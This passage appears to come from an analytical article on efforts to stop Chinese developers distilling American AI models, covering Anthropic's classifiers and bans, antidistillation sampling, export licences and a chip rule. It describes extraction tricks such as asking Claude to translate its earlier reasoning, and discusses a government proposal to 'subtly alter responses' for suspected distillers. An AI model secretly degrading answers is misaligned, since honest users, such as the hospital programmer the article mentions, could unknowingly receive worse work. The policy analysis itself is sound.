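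Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier, software that looks for attempts to extract reasoning. It has blocked, for example, requests to translate Claude's earlier reasoning into another language. Accounts that keep trying get lower usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, but only if the safeguard that blocked them wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began, which, like the charges, makes collecting answers more expensive.

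After a 90 per cent cut, a campaign as large as Alibaba's, at roughly 151 billion tokens of finished transcripts, would still yield 15 billion, which is plenty for fine-tuning. A 99 per cent cut would leave 1.5 billion and force the developer to be much more selective.

Anthropic can only count the extraction it detects, so the true reduction is smaller than its figure if some distillers have learned to look like ordinary customers. The figure also gives little information about transcripts that developers buy from data vendors. The reports from China discussed below are therefore useful, because they come from the people the defences are meant to stop.

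### What a 0.1 per cent error rate means

Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, below 0.1 per cent. Claude handles so many requests that even a rate this low could block many legitimate ones. If 10 million legitimate users each sent 100 requests in a day, a rate of 0.1 per cent would block 1 million of their 1 billion requests.

A programmer using Claude as an agent would notice more than someone asking an occasional question. If a task takes 50 requests and the errors fall at random, the chance that at least one of them hits the task is

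$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 4.9\%$$

The classifier's errors are probably concentrated among certain users. A teacher who asks Claude to show every step, or a researcher comparing several models on thousands of similar questions, looks more like a distiller than someone who wants a recipe. A few customers may repeatedly have requests blocked and still pay for them, while most never have one blocked.

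The share of blocks that fall on honest customers also depends on how many distillers there are. Let $H$ be the number of honest requests, $A$ the number from distillers, $f$ the false-positive rate and $d$ the share of distillers' requests that the classifier catches. The honest customers' share is

$$\frac{fH}{fH + dA}$$

Anthropic reported that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If a classifier screened a billion honest requests and 3 million from distillers, and it caught 95 per cent of the distillers' requests but wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of the honest ones, about 26 per cent of blocks would be mistakes. If the distillers then made only a tenth as many requests, that share would rise to 78 per cent with the same classifier. Since 0.1 per cent is an upper limit, the real shares may be considerably lower. Anthropic would need a quick way for customers to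 appeal, especially while it charges for blocked requests.

Anthropic acknowledged that the restrictions on reasoning forced some developers to rewrite software that relied on editing earlier parts of a conversation.

### Sharing information and altering answers

The September advisory gave American AI companies three recommendations. Detection is the closest of these to what Anthropic has done. The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions that produce far more traffic than one person could, and other accounts with the throughput of a large business.

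They also want model providers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to compare what they see. A distiller that sends a million requests through ten services may look like a large but ordinary customer to each. If the services compare payment details, network addresses and prompt wording, they can see that the requests belong to one campaign. However, comparing prompts could expose customers' private work to rivals, so providers would do better to exchange technical indicators than whole conversations.

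The most contentious recommendation is to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This could go beyond replacing reasoning with summaries. The advisory notes that Chinese developers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures. These checks work best where answers are easy to verify. If Claude gave a wrong price for a discounted jacket, or code that failed its tests, the developer could discard the example. Poor essays or research plans are harder to filter out.

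Researchers have tried to spoil the training value of answers without making them wrong. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, changed how the teacher chooses each token. In simplified form, their method gives every possible token $k$ a score of

$$\log T_k + \lambda \Delta_k$$

where $T_k$ is the teacher's usual probability for the token and $\Delta_k$ estimates how much a student would be harmed by learning from it. The teacher then favours tokens with high scores. At $\lambda = 0$ it behaves normally, and as $\lambda$ rises the answers become worse for students and, eventually, for customers. In tests on models with a few billion parameters, this harmed students more than simply making the teacher's choices more random did, for the same loss in the teacher's accuracy. Whether it would work against a company that filters its data and trains much larger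 models is uncertain.

An altered answer can harm an honest user more than a blocked request. Someone whose request is blocked knows it and can try another model, but a hospital programmer mistaken for a distiller might put subtly worse code into use without knowing it. Summarizing the model's reasoning is safer because it leaves the answer intact, and Anthropic's test suggests that it removes at least some of the output's training value.

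### Leaving the problem to the companies

If American companies can stop most extraction themselves, Washington has less reason to sanction Moonshot. Greg Brockman hinted at this in July when he described distillation as a technical issue, and Anthropic's October results strengthen the case. Defences that withhold most of the useful data can work without deterring anyone, which partly answers Just Security's objection that they fail to deter. Companies can also use them without establishing who is behind an account, and they give Beijing little to retaliate against.

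One company's defences can push distillers towards another's models, as Anthropic itself warned. Six weeks after that warning, Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot had turned to Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the safeguards had slowed its work and that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes. None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters.

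Providers also have a financial reason to tolerate distillers, who are paying customers. 许 reported that Anthropic said it had given up "meaningful" revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of their traffic. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, each trillion is worth $10 million. Anthropic can afford to lose that revenue, but a smaller provider or a reseller may prefer to take the money. This supports common minimum standards among providers more than it supports sanctions on Moonshot, though sanctions might still be needed against resellers that refuse to adopt the standards.

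### Licences for foreign access to Fable and Mythos

On 12 June 2026 the government tried a much blunter control, issuing a directive that required licences for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended Fable worldwide because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign.

A network address shows roughly where a request comes from, though a proxy can disguise the location, but it doesn't show the user's nationality. Nationality matters because US export law can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in California as an export to that person's home country. To keep serving only Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the identity documents of a very large number of customers within days.

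Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* that the halt lasted two weeks, after which Anthropic received limited permission to release Mythos 5. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Kitson, whose article draws on CNBC, warns that such restrictions may help Chinese developers, a concern Senator Gillibrand shared.

Jacob Helberg, the US official behind Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, said the curbs were meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Distillation was not the main public justification. While Fable was offline, nobody could collect new answers from it through Anthropic's service. But a licence requirement without reliable identity checks would have done little to stop companies already using false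 names.

It is also doubtful that using Fable from abroad counts as an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has long held that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they can't download it and don't receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley sets out this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer in Paris who asks Fable a question receives text but not the model's weights, so on the bureau's traditional view Anthropic exports nothing by answering.

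The government has two plausible replies. Some of the model's answers could contain controlled technology, such as instructions for making a restricted component, although that would justify controls on those answers more than on all access to the model. The government could also argue that the bureau wrote its opinions for ordinary software and may revise them for a model that can find flaws in a power company's systems. Commerce can act quickly by telling an individual company that a particular export needs a licence, as it did with Nvidia's chips in 2022, but there still has to be an export. The restriction ended before a court could settle the matter.

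### The November rule on overseas chips

In 2009 BIS concluded that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) described this loophole in the chip controls when Commerce announced its new rule on 16 November.

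BIS (2026) said the rule, which the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote or directed, would bring limits on remote access closer to those on shipping the chips. It does this mostly by controlling hardware. Since 19 November, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced US chip has needed a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and their subsidiaries. The requirement also applies if an existing data centre later changes its use and crosses the limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

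The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which regulators calculate by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit allows

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ chips}$$

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives similar figures, about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

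DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3 on Nvidia's H800, whose raw speed is similar to the H100's. At that rate, 750 chips could repeat the run in about 155 days, but a run ten times as large would take more than four years. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for fine-tuning, experiments and serving customers, but not for training a much larger model from scratch in a reasonable time.

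A Chinese developer could try to spread its work over several data centres. The rule counts linked sites together if they share resources and balance work as a single system, which should stop a provider from counting one large cluster as several smaller ones. Separate sites could still run separate experiments, or possibly generate the practice attempts that reinforcement learning needs. The limit appears to cover all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, so Moonshot might lose capacity because Alibaba was already renting from the same provider.

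The rule gives data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Commerce is taking comments until 19 January and could change the details. Because BIS considers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand a diversion risk, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to those countries, except chips for qualifying American-owned buyers.

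The rental market for computing power seems to have reacted. The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7 per cent from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. Other things affect the price, but it would be expected to fall if large customers had to leave.

### Moonshot's chips in Thailand

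In July, Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and also said that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models, according to *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies. Stan reported that the alleged conduct breached US export rules, but acquiring servers and using someone else's are legally different.

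Supplying the servers to Moonshot would have required a licence, even if they never entered China. BIS confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that a licence requirement dating from November 2023 covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau headquartered entities worldwide*, 2026). A seller that delivered GB300s to a Moonshot subsidiary in Bangkok without a licence would have broken that rule.

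Renting GB300s from a Thai data centre was probably lawful in July. According to Wiley, US export controls did not bar overseas data centres from providing such access until the November rule. The rule also makes claims about the legal status of earlier rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". If Moonshot only rented the chips, the conduct Kratsios described was probably a legal use of this loophole.

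The evidence supports part of what he said. According to KIberblick, The Information reported that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing K3. Reuters' sources say Moonshot rents overseas computing power to train its models. Neither report establishes that Moonshot owned GB300 servers. CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts* reports that BIS was investigating in July whether Chinese companies such as Moonshot were getting advanced chips illegally, and that Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. Purchase records or a server's serial numbers would settle ownership much more easily than any test could show that K3 learned from Fable.

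### What is late, and why

On 26 November Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported that tighter limits on access to American models had already slowed Chinese developers and that the new chip rule could cause further delays. A day later, EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) added announcements from two companies.

| Development | Status in late November 2026 | Cause given |
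|---|---|---|
| Z.AI misses its November target for GLM-5.5 | Happened, according to two people | Partly distillation safeguards, according to one of them |
| Moonshot's work slows | Happened, according to one person | Distillation safeguards |
| GLM-5.5 slips to early 2027 or later | Forecast by one person | New chip rule |
| Kimi K4 slips to about mid-2027 | Forecast, if Moonshot loses all overseas computing power | New chip rule |
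| Tencent delays its next model | Announced by Tencent | Chip controls, according to an analyst |
| Alibaba's cloud growth slows until 2028 | Forecast by Alibaba | Chip controls, according to an analyst |

The only missed deadline in the Reuters report is Z.AI's, which had passed a few weeks earlier at most. The November rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay, since it took effect on 19 November and gives existing data centres until February. Distillation safeguards are a more likely cause, since Anthropic had introduced several of its defences by October, but the source said they were only "partly" responsible. GLM-5.5 is also designed to have about four times as many parameters as the model behind GLM-5.4, and developers often underestimate how long such a jump will take. Z.AI had still hoped to finish by the end of the year.

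At Moonshot's usual pace of six months between major releases, Kimi K4 would follow K3 in about January 2027, so it is not late yet. The forecast of mid-2027 depends on Moonshot losing all access to overseas computing power. The November rule does not by itself require this, since it permits capacity below the limit and allows for licences. Moonshot is also trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Constantin. In the meantime it has kept improving K3, and by 3 December Raschka was comparing Kimi K3.1 Pro with the American models.

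Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blames chip controls for the wider slowdown. Tencent and Alibaba's problems support her view because the companies announced them themselves, and because reduced access to Claude's answers could not explain slower growth in Alibaba's cloud business. The sources attribute the delays so far at Z.AI and Moonshot more to safeguards, and future delays more to chips.

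Comparing Z.AI with Moonshot may soon provide a rough test of how much the chip rule matters. Z.AI has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, while Moonshot depends on computing power rented abroad. If Moonshot falls further behind schedule than Z.AI after February, the most likely reason will be that it lost access to American chips.
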